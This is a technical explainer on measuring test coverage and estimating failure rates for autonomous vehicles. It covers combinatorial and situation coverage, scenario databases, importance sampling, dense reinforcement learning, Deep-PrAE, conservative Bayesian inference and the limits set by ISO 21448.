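Suppose only one parameter varies, the distance at which a pedestrian steps out. The threshold is 0.8 and the score changes by at most 0.1 per metre. A test at 10 metres that scores 0.3 covers everything from 5 to 15 metres, because the score cannot rise by the remaining 0.5 in less than 5 metres. A test at 6 metres that scores 0.7 covers only 5 to 7 metres. The covered range shrinks as the score approaches the threshold, so each test covers least near the risky region, where engineers most need to know what happens.

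More parameters make the problem much worse. A test that covers a fifth of each parameter's range covers a fifth of a space with one parameter, but only about a ten-millionth of a space with ten.

The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes how engineers use such bounds in general. They divide the space into cells, collect data in every cell, and use the bound to extend each result to its whole cell. If they sample at random instead, the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence.

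Engineers have to get the value of L from knowledge of the system rather than from test results, because the steepest change between tested scenarios is only a lower limit on the steepest change anywhere.

A learned detector can break the bound altogether. Suppose that a detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence between 0 and 1, and reports a pedestrian if the confidence is at least 0.5. The confidence falls slowly as the car park gets darker and drops below 0.5 at 20 lux. At 20.1 lux the car brakes and the run scores 0.3. At 19.9 lux the detector reports nothing, the car hits the pedestrian and the run scores 1. The score rises by 0.7 within 0.2 lux, and the slope would be steeper between two tests closer to 20 lux on either side, so no finite L is large enough.

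Engineers who had tested only brighter car parks might have estimated L at 0.05 per lux. A test at 25 lux that scored 0.3 would then appear to cover everything from 15 to 35 lux, even though the car hits the pedestrian below 20 lux.

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) reports the same limit for simulated control systems, which are much simpler than cars. Its coverage guarantee holds for values of L up to 5.77, well above the system's own value of 1.27. But no finite L applies to a mode in which the system suddenly resets, and all the danger measured in the paper comes from that mode.

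For the detector, engineers could apply the bound to the confidence instead of the collision score. In this example the confidence changes slowly, so they could tell from a value of 0.52 that the switching point was near. This works less well for real detectors, because a small change to an image can change the confidence a lot.

### Cells, pairs and triples

Most teams give up the guarantee, pick a few values for each parameter, and report the share of the combinations they tested. This still assumes that the untested values in between behave like the tested ones, although the percentage no longer shows this assumption.

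The earlier example of ten parameters with ten values each has 10 billion combinations, too many to run. Combinatorial testing therefore counts combinations of only t parameters at a time. In pairwise testing, where t = 2, the tests must include every pair of values for every pair of parameters. The example has 45 pairs of parameters with 100 pairs of values each, which makes 4,500 pairs of values to cover.

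Each test covers 45 of the 4,500 value pairs, one for each pair of parameters, so covering them all takes at least 100 tests. A standard construction does it in 121. Engineers call such a set of tests a covering array. The table shows what share of larger combinations the same 121 tests cover.

| Parameters per combination (t) | Combinations | Lower limit on tests needed | Most that 121 tests can cover |
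|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,500 | 100 | 100% |
| 3 | 120,000 | 1,000 | 12.1% |
| 4 | 2,100,000 | 10,000 | 1.21% |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 | 0.0000012% |

Pairwise testing can miss any failure that needs three particular values at once. Suppose the car overlooks a pedestrian only if the sun is low, the road is wet and the pedestrian's clothes are dark. The 121 tests include low sun with a wet road, low sun with dark clothes, and a wet road with dark clothes, but these pairs may be in three different tests, each with a harmless third value. A triple picked at random has at most a 12% chance of being among the tests.

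Even a failure that needs only two values can go unnoticed if the other values in the test hide it. For example, in the only test that combines low sun with dark clothes, the pedestrian may be walking away from the car. If the tested speeds are 20 and 30 kilometres an hour, the count also leaves out any failure that occurs only at 23.

The case for the method is mostly empirical. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of software failures. This doesn't justify testing only pairs, and covering every combination of four inputs takes at least 100 times as many tests here as covering every pair. The studies also concern software in general, and learned driving systems may fail differently. The paper uses covering arrays for discrete choices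 and a guided search for continuous parameters, which helps find failures between the chosen values.

*ComOpT* (2021) describes a tool that picks each new scenario to cover as many untested combinations as possible. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), the tool found numerous failures in Baidu's Apollo. The tool leaves out impossible combinations, such as a left turn on a straight road, because 100% coverage would otherwise be unreachable. But somebody has to decide which combinations are impossible, and if they exclude a possible one by mistake, coverage can reach 100% without that combination being tested.

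### Situations and classes of situation

Parameters are an awkward way to describe traffic because the number of road users changes from moment to moment. *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) proposes measuring the range of situations in which engineers have tested a robot as a percentage, with 100% achievable in practice. Kilometres driven can't be expressed this way because they have no upper limit, and neither can failures found, because nobody knows the total.

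The idea has spread slowly. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reviewed 26 publications and found that 6 used situation coverage. Another 8 measured the share of predefined scenarios tested, such as changing lanes or following a vehicle, and 12 measured the share of requirements tested.

Situation coverage has not been much better than random testing at finding faults. In the earlier study with seven planted faults, it had only a slight advantage. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, found about the same number of planted faults with either method at simulated junctions, although situation coverage revealed more about the car's weaknesses. A high coverage figure is therefore poor evidence that the tests have found the faults.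 In a safety case, it is more useful as a record of what the engineers tested and what they left out.

A classifier tree produces such a record automatically. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) arranges the features of traffic in a tree and defines each one with a logical formula. For example, a car counts as driving through a junction if it is in one for at least 80% of the recorded moments. A program cuts the recorded drives into short segments and checks which formulas hold for each. Every permitted combination of features is a class, and coverage is the share of classes that occurred at least once.

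The tree also determines how many classes there are. Suppose it separates junctions from other roads. At a junction, there may or may not be oncoming traffic, and a pedestrian may or may not be crossing, which gives four classes. On other roads, the tree only distinguishes whether a pedestrian is crossing, which gives two. If each of the six classes can occur in sun, rain or fog, the total is 18. The tree excludes combinations that make no sense from the count, such as a lane change on a road with one lane.

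Schallau and colleagues ran 100 five-minute simulations in CARLA and treated every vehicle in turn as the car under test. This gave 113,767 segments, or 1,104 hours of driving. They classified the same segments with one large tree and five smaller trees taken from it.

| What the tree describes | Classes that occurred |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
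| Pedestrians crossing in different surroundings | over 90% |
| Other moving road users | 72% |
| Roads, signs and moving road users | 48% |
| Everything above | 26% |

The driving is the same in every row, so the difference between 100% and 26% comes entirely from the description. A team that wanted a higher figure could choose a smaller tree.

With the largest tree, 3,702 classes never occurred. Some may be impossible, because the tree gives only an upper limit on the number of real classes. Thousands of missing classes are too many to review usefully, so the researchers looked for pairs of features that never occurred together. One was a stop sign in heavy traffic, which is common on real roads. Such missing pairs are a better guide to what to test next than the 26% figure.

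The count also doesn't show how thin the coverage is. In the tree for roads, signs and moving road users, 15 of the 175 observed classes accounted for three quarters of the segments. On roads with several lanes, the car overtook in only 0.25% of segments, but a class with overtaking counts as covered after it appears once.

### What the measures found in real traffic

A database of recorded traffic raises two coverage questions: whether the scenarios in it represent the ODD, and whether they capture everything of interest in the recordings. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, tried to answer both with drone recordings of German motorways. They treated each of more than 100,000 vehicles as the car under test, and a program found over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as a vehicle cutting in.

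For the ODD they used 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left". If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, the coverage for a required number n is

Coverage(n) = (1 / (n · number of tags · number of categories)) · Σ_L Σ_C min(n, N(L, C))

The minimum prevents thousands of common cases from making up for a missing rare one. Coverage was 100% for n = 10. The rarest combination, in which the car changed lanes ahead of another vehicle while a nearby vehicle moved right, occurred 12 times.

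None of the 18 tags describes weather, light or the road surface, so a car maker could truthfully report 100% coverage for these recordings even if they included no scenarios in rain.

On the other question, the figure was lower, with only about 75% of the recorded moments belonging to any scenario. In the rest, no other vehicle was doing anything that fitted the ten categories. Adding the category "no leading vehicle" would raise the figure to 100% without any new recordings. De Gelder and colleagues warn that two categories as vague as "on a motorway" and "not on a motorway" would also give 100%.

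They also calculated what share of the nearby vehicles had a main part in at least one scenario. The share was 100% for vehicles within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, but much lower once they included neighbouring lanes and vehicles behind, because only one of the ten categories gives a main part to a vehicle that stays behind the car. This gap is useful to know about because a car that brakes hard for no reason endangers the driver behind it.

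Reporting several of these measures together makes it harder to get a good coverage figure from a poor description. Vague categories capture every moment but leave many vehicles out. Making the categories narrower captures more detail, but some will then contain too few scenarios to have every tag.

Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, write that coverage analysis usually considers one factor at a time, or at most two or three together. They represent each traffic scene as a network, with road users as points and relations such as "following" or "in the next lane" as lines. A program then searches each network for 18 patterns that they drew by hand. They compared 17,000 real scenes from six American cities with 2,050 simulated scenes from CARLA.

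The vehicle ahead pulled out of the lane at an intersection in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. That 0.3% is about six scenes, so a yes-or-no count would treat the pattern as covered. Within a pattern that both data sets contained, the simulation had hardly any vehicles in the next lane driving at 12 to 15 metres a second. Comparing a simulation with real traffic in this way finds gaps that a list of covered patterns would miss. But the comparison is limited to what the patterns describe, and together they covered only 62% of the points in the networks.

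### Who checks the labels

All of these figures depend on a person or program correctly identifying what each test contained. Simulators that generate traffic with AI make this harder, because a team may ask for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and get a dry afternoon with no pedestrian. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separately counts the conditions a team requested, the conditions that occurred, and the conditions with valid evidence. Valid evidence excludes duplicates and failures that the simulator caused.

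Cui and colleagues sent 360 requests to one such simulator. The result matched the request fully in 304 cases and partly in the other 56. A team that measured coverage by counting its requests would have overstated it.

Labelling real driving is slow work for people. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, put it at 10 to 15 minutes per scene. Their alternative is a small model that imitates the labels of a large one. The labels are types of conflict from an American study of human drivers, such as turning across another vehicle's path. The researchers, from Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, used 90,000 real scenes of 5 to 15 seconds and proceeded in four steps:

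1. A mostly automated tool, designed by experts, labelled 10,000 scenes.
2. The team trained a large vision-language model on 8,000 of these and kept 2,000 for testing.
3. The large model labelled the other 80,000 scenes.
4. The small model, SCOUT, learned to reproduce the large model's labels from the driving software's internal data, without looking at the video.

On the test scenes, the large model's average F1 score was 0.84 and SCOUT's was 0.80. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 for the large model, so a company could use it to label far more of its driving.

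The first step is the weak point because Yildiz and colleagues treat the automated tool's labels as human ground truth. The scores therefore mostly measure agreement with another program. If the tool always misses a certain kind of conflict, both models can learn the same mistake and still score well.

The denominator is uncertain too. The paper gives 68 as the number of conflict types in the groups it tested, but its table lists 75. A fleet that had encountered 60 of them would have 88% coverage if the total is 68, or 80% if it is 75. The agreement figures are also odd. The large model got every label right in 76.2% of scenes but agreed on only 84.5% of individual labels. If both figures counted all labels, about 65% of the labels in the remaining scenes would have to be wrong, so the second figure probably counts something narrower.

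For coverage, false alarms do more harm than misses. If a certain conflict never occurred in the 90,000 scenes, but the model wrongly reported it in one scene in a thousand, the records would show 90 examples and the conflict would count as covered. People can catch such errors by checking a few examples of each type, starting with the rare ones, without reviewing all 90,000 scenes.

That check would not find conflicts that SCOUT missed, and SCOUT may miss some of the same conflicts as the car. SCOUT reads the internal data of the software under test, so if that software did not register a pedestrian, SCOUT may be unable to recognise the conflict. The scene may not even reach SCOUT, because interesting scenes are selected using onboard data such as braking and the distance to a collision. Engineers could reduce this risk by having people label a random sample of the raw video.

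### Two teams, the same tests, 100% each

Suppose that two teams receive the results of the same four tests of the parking car:

| Test | Car's speed | Pedestrian comes from | Light | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow | Left | Night | Dry |
| 2 | Slow | Right | Night | Wet |
| 3 | Fast | Left | Day | Dry |
| 4 | Fast | Right | Day | Wet |

Team A describes scenarios by speed and direction. All four combinations occur, so its coverage is 100%. Team B describes them by light and floor and also gets 100%. A third team that used all four parameters would have 16 combinations and report 25%. It would also notice that the car never drove fast at night, which is probably the most important case.

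Neither team miscalculated or hid a result. The figure measures how much of a list a set of tests covers, so "100% coverage" is incomplete without the list, just as a claim that a car is safe is incomplete without an ODD.

Having everyone use the same published list would help a great deal. Teams A and B could no longer both report 100%, and a regulator could compare companies. Outsiders could also read the list and object that, for example, it has no entry for a child sitting on the floor. Such a list could build on two international standards that de Gelder and colleagues point to, ISO 34503 for describing an ODD and ISO 34504 for tagging scenarios.

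A shared vocabulary is not quite enough to calculate combined coverage. *scenario.center* (Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein, 2024) found that existing scenario databases either lacked city traffic or could not put scenarios of the same type into one parameter space. Two recorded left turns might have different parameters, so nobody could calculate their combined coverage of the space of left turns. The paper's database converts all recordings to one format and applies the same detection rules to each. Companies would also have to agree on details such as the width of the grid cells, the number of examples required, and how long a car must be in a junction for the segment to count.

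Even then, comparable figures can be inadequate, because anything missing from the shared list will be missing from every company's tests. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that an ODD is too complex to describe as a tree. If the list is published, a company can also tune its car to pass tests of the 16 combinations, and its coverage will look the same as that of a company whose car is safe in conditions between those tested.

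The percentage also gives every entry the same weight. The parking car might meet one of the 16 combinations every evening and another once in ten years, but leaving out either one lowers the coverage to 94%.

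## Coverage as a share of probability

If the parking car parks twice a day, leaving out of the tests a combination that it meets every evening leaves half of its parking untested, while leaving out one that it meets once in ten years leaves only about 0.014% untested. Coverage in this second sense is a share of probability, so each scenario counts in proportion to how often the vehicle will meet it.

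Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic, and F the set of scenarios in which the vehicle fails. The failure probability is then

μ = Σ_{x∈F} P(x)

with an integral in place of the sum where the parameters are continuous. Reliability engineers call the distribution P the operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, separate tests that look for as many failures as possible from tests that assess reliability, which depend on the operational profile. The yield of a guided search is therefore no estimate of μ.

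### Road testing and the rule of three

Road testing needs no model of P, because real traffic supplies the scenarios in their true proportions. If a car fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence, solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

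p ≈ 3/n

If a vehicle completes 300 parking manoeuvres without a collision, engineers can use the rule of three to put the collision rate below about 1% per manoeuvre with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were above 1%, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that the rate is below 1%.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied this reasoning to deaths. Crashes killed 32,719 people on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show that its rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years.

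That is the easiest case. After one death, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7 and the distance rises to about 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes far more driving, because random variation can easily hide the difference between two similar rates. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results at 95% confidence. The last column gives the distance that a fleet that really is 20% safer would have to drive to have an 80% chance of showing it.

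| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

For a fleet with a death rate only 5% below the human one, the distance is 215 billion miles.

### What today's mileage shows

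When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has driven 271 million miles without a human driver, according to Loupia's September report, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo adds 50 million miles a quarter, so the total has very probably passed 275 million since September.

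This is enough to compare injury and crash rates with those of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. Over that distance, Waymo had about 64 crashes and human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

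Serious injuries are rarer, but the comparison is still fairly clear. Waymo (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, over 220 million miles up to March 2026. The company's safety dashboard puts the difference at 47 crashes, which implies that Waymo had about 3 where human drivers would have had about 50. For a count of 3, the 95% upper limit is 7.8, so Waymo's rate is probably below a sixth of the human rate, if the human figure is right.

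At the 2013 national death rate, 220 million miles of driving would produce only 2.4 deaths, so even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because catastrophic crashes are rare and the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

Any such bound also holds only for the mix of traffic that produced it. Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles account for 90% of the 220 million miles, and Atlanta for 5.4 million. If nobody had died in a crash with a Waymo car in Atlanta, the rule of three would put the death rate there below 56 per 100 million miles, a bound 51 times the human rate. A company that moved most of its cars to Atlanta could not rely on the overall bound.

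The vehicle also has to stay the same. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out, in a mailing-list post by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that Kalra and Paddock assume the system and its pattern of use don't change, but Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software.

### Importance sampling

Plain simulation is cheaper than driving but needs just as many trials. Measuring a failure rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, by Kalra and Paddock's formula, so a rate of one in a million takes 96 million runs. Importance sampling reduces this number. Engineers draw scenarios from a distribution q that contains more danger than real traffic, then multiply each failure by a weight that corrects for the excess:

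μ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ 1_F(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from q

Here 1_F(x) is 1 if the vehicle fails in scenario x and 0 otherwise. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a pillar in one of every 10,000 parking runs, and the engineers make it happen in half of their simulations. Each such run has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 1/5,000. If 50 of 10,000 simulations end in a collision, all in runs where the pedestrian steps out, the estimate is (50 × 1/5,000)/10,000, or one in a million. Plain simulation would have needed about a million runs to produce one collision.

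The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals μ on average over many repetitions, if q(x) is above zero for every possible scenario in which the vehicle can fail. This guarantee applies only to the distribution P that the engineers put into the formula, and any one estimate can still be far from μ.

### Dense reinforcement learning

The hard part is choosing q. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains the surrounding traffic to drive dangerously at selected moments. It starts from a traffic model, based on large American datasets of ordinary driving, that gives every surrounding vehicle a probability for each possible manoeuvre. A danger measure identifies the vehicle best placed to cause a crash and the manoeuvre that would cause it. A neural network then sets the probability of that manoeuvre, anywhere from 0.1%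 to 99.9%, while all the other vehicles drive as they normally would. Changing so few choices limits the variance of the weights, because each weight is a product over all the time steps of a run and its variance can grow exponentially with the number of altered choices.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on the related task of causing as many crashes as possible, because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. Dense reinforcement learning deletes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together. On a simulated three-lane motorway, this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network then learned to cause crashes.

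To estimate the crash rate, Feng and colleagues used a different reward, derived from the variance of the estimate. It penalises crashes with large weights, which would make the estimate erratic. But a network that collects its own training data can escape the penalty by avoiding the crashes that are hardest to evaluate. When the team trained a network this way, the resulting traffic gave a crash rate that was too low. They therefore collected the data with a fixed rule, which chose the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

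In the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane motorway. It crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million runs in ordinary traffic and in 3.2 of every thousand in the trained traffic. Estimating the true rate to within 30% took 190 million ordinary runs or an average of 91,000 trained ones, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were 20,000 times more common in the trained traffic, but they had unequal weights, so it took about 290 of them to match the precision of 30 ordinary crashes.

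The team also carried out 234 million ordinary runs, and the two methods produced matching crash rates and types of crash. This is the best evidence for the method, but the check is possible only with a car that crashes often enough in ordinary runs. The trained traffic also worked for a second driving model without retraining, which matters because the speed-up counts only test runs, not the computing time for training.

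The largest speed-ups, more than 100,000-fold, came from tests in which a real car reacted to simulated vehicles on two test tracks. The tests took 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, while tests with ordinary traffic would have taken more than 20 million on each. But the team used a simplified traffic model, so the crash rates are for traffic in that model.

Every experiment produces a crash rate per run under the team's traffic model. The model varies the other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not, for example, the weather. It also cannot give the right weight to a kind of traffic that nobody recorded.

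### When the search misses a region

Suppose a car has two failure regions. It meets region A in 1 of every million runs and region B in 4, so μ is 5 in a million. A search has found A but not B. The engineers draw half of their scenarios from A and half from ordinary traffic, which keeps q above zero everywhere. A failure in A then has a weight of 2 in a million, because A makes up one millionth of real traffic and half of the tests.

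About 5,000 of 10,000 runs fall in A, which gives

μ̂ ≈ 5,000 × 0.000002 / 10,000 = 1 in a million

The usual formula gives a standard error of 1% of this value. The engineers would therefore report a failure rate of 1.00 ± 0.02 in a million, when the true rate is 5 in a million.

The runs from ordinary traffic had only a 2% chance of hitting B (5,000 runs at 4 in a million each). If one did hit B, that single failure would have a weight of 2 and raise the estimate to about 201 in a million. If 100 teams repeated the exercise, about 98 would report 1 in a million and two would report 201. Their average would be the correct value of 5, as the theory requires, but none of the teams would report 5.

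The results of the 98 teams show no sign of the mistake, and more runs at first make those results look more trustworthy. After 100,000 runs, the reported error has fallen to 0.3%, but the chance of having missed B is still 82%.

These teams' 5,000 ordinary runs contained no failure outside A, so by the rule of three they could claim that the probability of failures outside A is at most 3/5,000, or 600 in a million. They know the danger in A to within about 2% and almost nothing about the danger outside it. Lowering the bound for failures outside A to 4 in a million would take 750,000 ordinary runs, and more sampling in A would not reduce that number.

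Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, considered a parameter that has a bell-shaped distribution with a failure region in each tail. They proved that if the sampler concentrates on one tail, the estimate will very probably be too low while the reported error looks acceptable. They also tested a problem with two parameters and two failure regions. A simple version of the cross-entropy method, which moves its samples step by step towards the failures it has found, found only one region, and its estimates were about 50% too low, with a reported error mostly below 5%. Another standard method gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low.

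### An upper bound instead of an estimate

Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation, or Deep-PrAE, deals with unknown regions by treating every scenario as dangerous until a test rules it out. It works in four steps:

1. Simulate a first batch of scenarios, chosen by any search method, and label each one as a crash or not.
2. Use the safe runs to work out which other scenarios must be safe, and presume that all the rest are dangerous.
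3. Train a neural network to draw a smoother boundary, and adjust it until it accepts nothing as safe that step 2 did not.
4. Find the most likely scenarios in the different parts of the presumed dangerous set, and use importance sampling around all of them to estimate the probability of the whole set.

The presumed dangerous set contains the real one, so its probability is at least μ. The last step doesn't require a simulator, because the network's output determines which scenarios count as dangerous.

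Step 2 assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a scenario is dangerous, so is every scenario at least as extreme in all parameters. If the car passes one test safely, every milder scenario is therefore also safe. For example, if a car copes when the vehicle 20 metres ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it should also cope with gentler braking at a longer distance.

This assumption fails for the parking car. A pedestrian walking at 2 metres a second may clear the car's path before it arrives, while one walking at 1.2 metres a second is hit. Deep-PrAE would count the safe test with the fast pedestrian as proof that slower pedestrians are safe too, so its "upper bound" could be below the true rate.

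Engineers also have to know whether raising or lowering each parameter increases the danger, and the parameters have to follow a normal distribution, although Arief and colleagues expect the method to extend to some others. If all of this holds, the result will be at least (1 − ε)μ with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where μ is the crash probability under the assumed distribution and ε and δ are small values that the engineers choose. A poor first batch of tests doesn't invalidate the bound, but can make it too high to be useful.

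In the driving experiment, a simulated car follows another for a minute while the leading car's acceleration changes at random every four seconds, which gives 15 parameters. Arief and colleagues calculate that Deep-PrAE could check whether the crash rate is below one in 100 million with 1,000 runs in about 400 seconds, whereas plain simulation would take 3.7 months. The true rate was unknown because plain simulation never produced a crash. The team describes the task as only close to monotone, so the formal guarantee does not strictly apply. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) develops the same method and again aims for bounds.

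### Guarantees from random scenarios

Random sampling gives a guarantee without any assumption about the shape of the failure region. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling*, call a car safe in a set of traffic states if it never leaves that set. An example is the set of states in which the car keeps at least a certain distance from the vehicle ahead. The engineers draw N starting states independently from the set and simulate each one. If no run leaves the set, they can say with confidence 1 − β that at most a share ε of the starting states leads out of it, provided that

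N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

This is Kalra and Paddock's formula with scenarios in place of miles. For 99% confidence and a share of one in a thousand, it gives 4,603 runs. The formula does not include the number of parameters, so adding parameters does not multiply the number of tests, whereas it does when engineers fill the scenario space with boxes.

ε is a share of the distribution from which the engineers drew the starting states. If they drew them evenly from the whole set, the remaining 0.1% might contain the busiest moments in the car park. A car that met those states in 2% of its real parking could crash that often without contradicting the guarantee. If they drew the states from real traffic instead, ε would be a limit on μ, but one failure in a thousand runs is far too many. A limit of one in 100 million would take 460 million runs.

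The formal guarantee also covers only a single time step. At ten steps a second, a one-minute run has 600 steps, so a failure rate of one in a thousand per step would be alarming. Engineers can avoid this problem by simulating each scenario to its end and counting the whole run as one trial. In the basic version, the car and the traffic always react the same way to the same state. A more general version also draws other road users' actions at random, and the guarantee then also depends on the distribution of those actions.

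### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything engineers know before road testing begins, such as the results of design reviews and simulations. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. It starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a plausibility to each failure rate before the test, and updates it with the test results. When failures are very rare, however, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a full distribution.

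Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for a probability θ that the failure rate meets an ambitious goal g, then use the least favourable prior that agrees with this statement. After n miles without a failure, the probability that the rate is below a required limit p is at least

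C = θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The least favourable prior puts all of the probability θ at g, the worst rate that still meets the goal, and the rest just above p, where an unacceptable rate is hardest to tell from an acceptable one.

Suppose a company aims to be 100 times safer than human drivers and wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the company has met its goal needs 69 million miles without a death. One who is only 10% sure needs 476 million, which is more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The 69 million miles only raise the first assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%. Most of that confidence comes from the initial 90%, which the safety case has to support with other evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the record of similar systems and a simple backup system that engineers can verify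 without relying on machine learning.

After a single death, the assessor who was 90% sure would need about 1.6 billion miles by the same method. The assessor's statement allows for a rate as low as one death in 10¹⁵ miles, and a death would be nearly impossible for a car that safe. The least favourable prior puts the favourable 90% at that rate, so the death is strong evidence against the car being in the favourable group.

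The guarantee is only as reliable as the assessor's statement, and it applies only to the traffic in which the car drove. It also assumes that the miles are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the independence assumption and finds that doubts about independence eventually undermine the confidence gained from failure-free driving. A very long clean record could mean that the fleet keeps repeating the same easy test. A record with some failures, by contrast, can allow confidence to keep growing towards certainty.

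The method can also apply evidence from one city to another. If the assessor is certain that the car is at least as safe in city B as in city A, 69 million clean miles in A are enough for both. If the assessor is 99% certain, the company needs another 19 million miles in B. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice the original distance. In a smaller example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), the car has completed 200 scenarios without failure in its new surroundings. A thousand clean scenarios from the old surroundings raise confidence from 84% to 90%, and further ones add very little, because the assessor's initial statements limit how much the old evidence can raise confidence.

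A company could also make a more modest claim that covers only a limited future distance. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a method by Bishop and colleagues that puts a lower limit on the probability that the cars will drive that distance without a failure. The company starts with a small amount of driving to limit the risk, and each stage completed without a failure supports a stronger prediction for the next.

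## Coverage of situations nobody listed

Cars on real roads meet situations that no engineer thought of, but a simulator can only run what somebody has described. The car industry's standard for this problem, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". ISO (2022) defines this as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, meaning gaps in the specification or components that work as designed but are not good enough. The standard applies to a working camera that cannot make out a pedestrian against a low sun, but not to a camera with a broken cable, which a different standard covers.

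The standard sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them. For the parking car, the four groups could contain these examples:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult crosses in daylight, and tests show that the car stops | Tests show that the car misses people in dark clothes at night |
| Unknown | Somebody pushes a row of trolleys past; the car would stop, but nobody has checked | A child sits on the floor behind a pillar |

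*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes the aim as making the group of unknown, hazardous scenarios as small as possible. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), engineers have to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. A guided search mainly helps evaluate known scenarios.

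The word "hazardous" is less clear than the table suggests. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found that the standard defines a hazard in terms of "hazardous behaviour" but never defines that phrase. In their example, a car follows a truck with plates of ice on its roof and does not drop back because it cannot see the ice well. They count the short distance as a hazard even if no ice falls, but a team that counted only collisions would class the same drive as safe. The two teams would then disagree about the size of every hazardous group. A second edition of the standard is in preparation, and the Serbian standards body ISS dates the start of work on its draft to July 2026.

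### Why a search stays inside its list

Let x stand for the parameters on the engineers' list and z for everything else about a real situation. Whether the car fails depends on both, so the true risk score is f(x, z). A simulator has to give z some value, usually a default z₀ that nobody chose deliberately, so the search explores only f(x, z₀).

For the seated child from the first section, the missing parameter is posture, which is part of z. If the car fails only for that child, every simulation with an upright pedestrian is safe whatever the values of x. The surrogate model then predicts that the whole space is safe, and its uncertainty shrinks with each run. A better algorithm or a million more runs would not reveal the failure.

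In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) makes the same complaint about simulation and closed test tracks: "Only tests things you have thought of!" Repairing the failures that a simulation finds does not remove this limit. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out that a system that passes a test suite after repairs is free only of the faults the suite can find.

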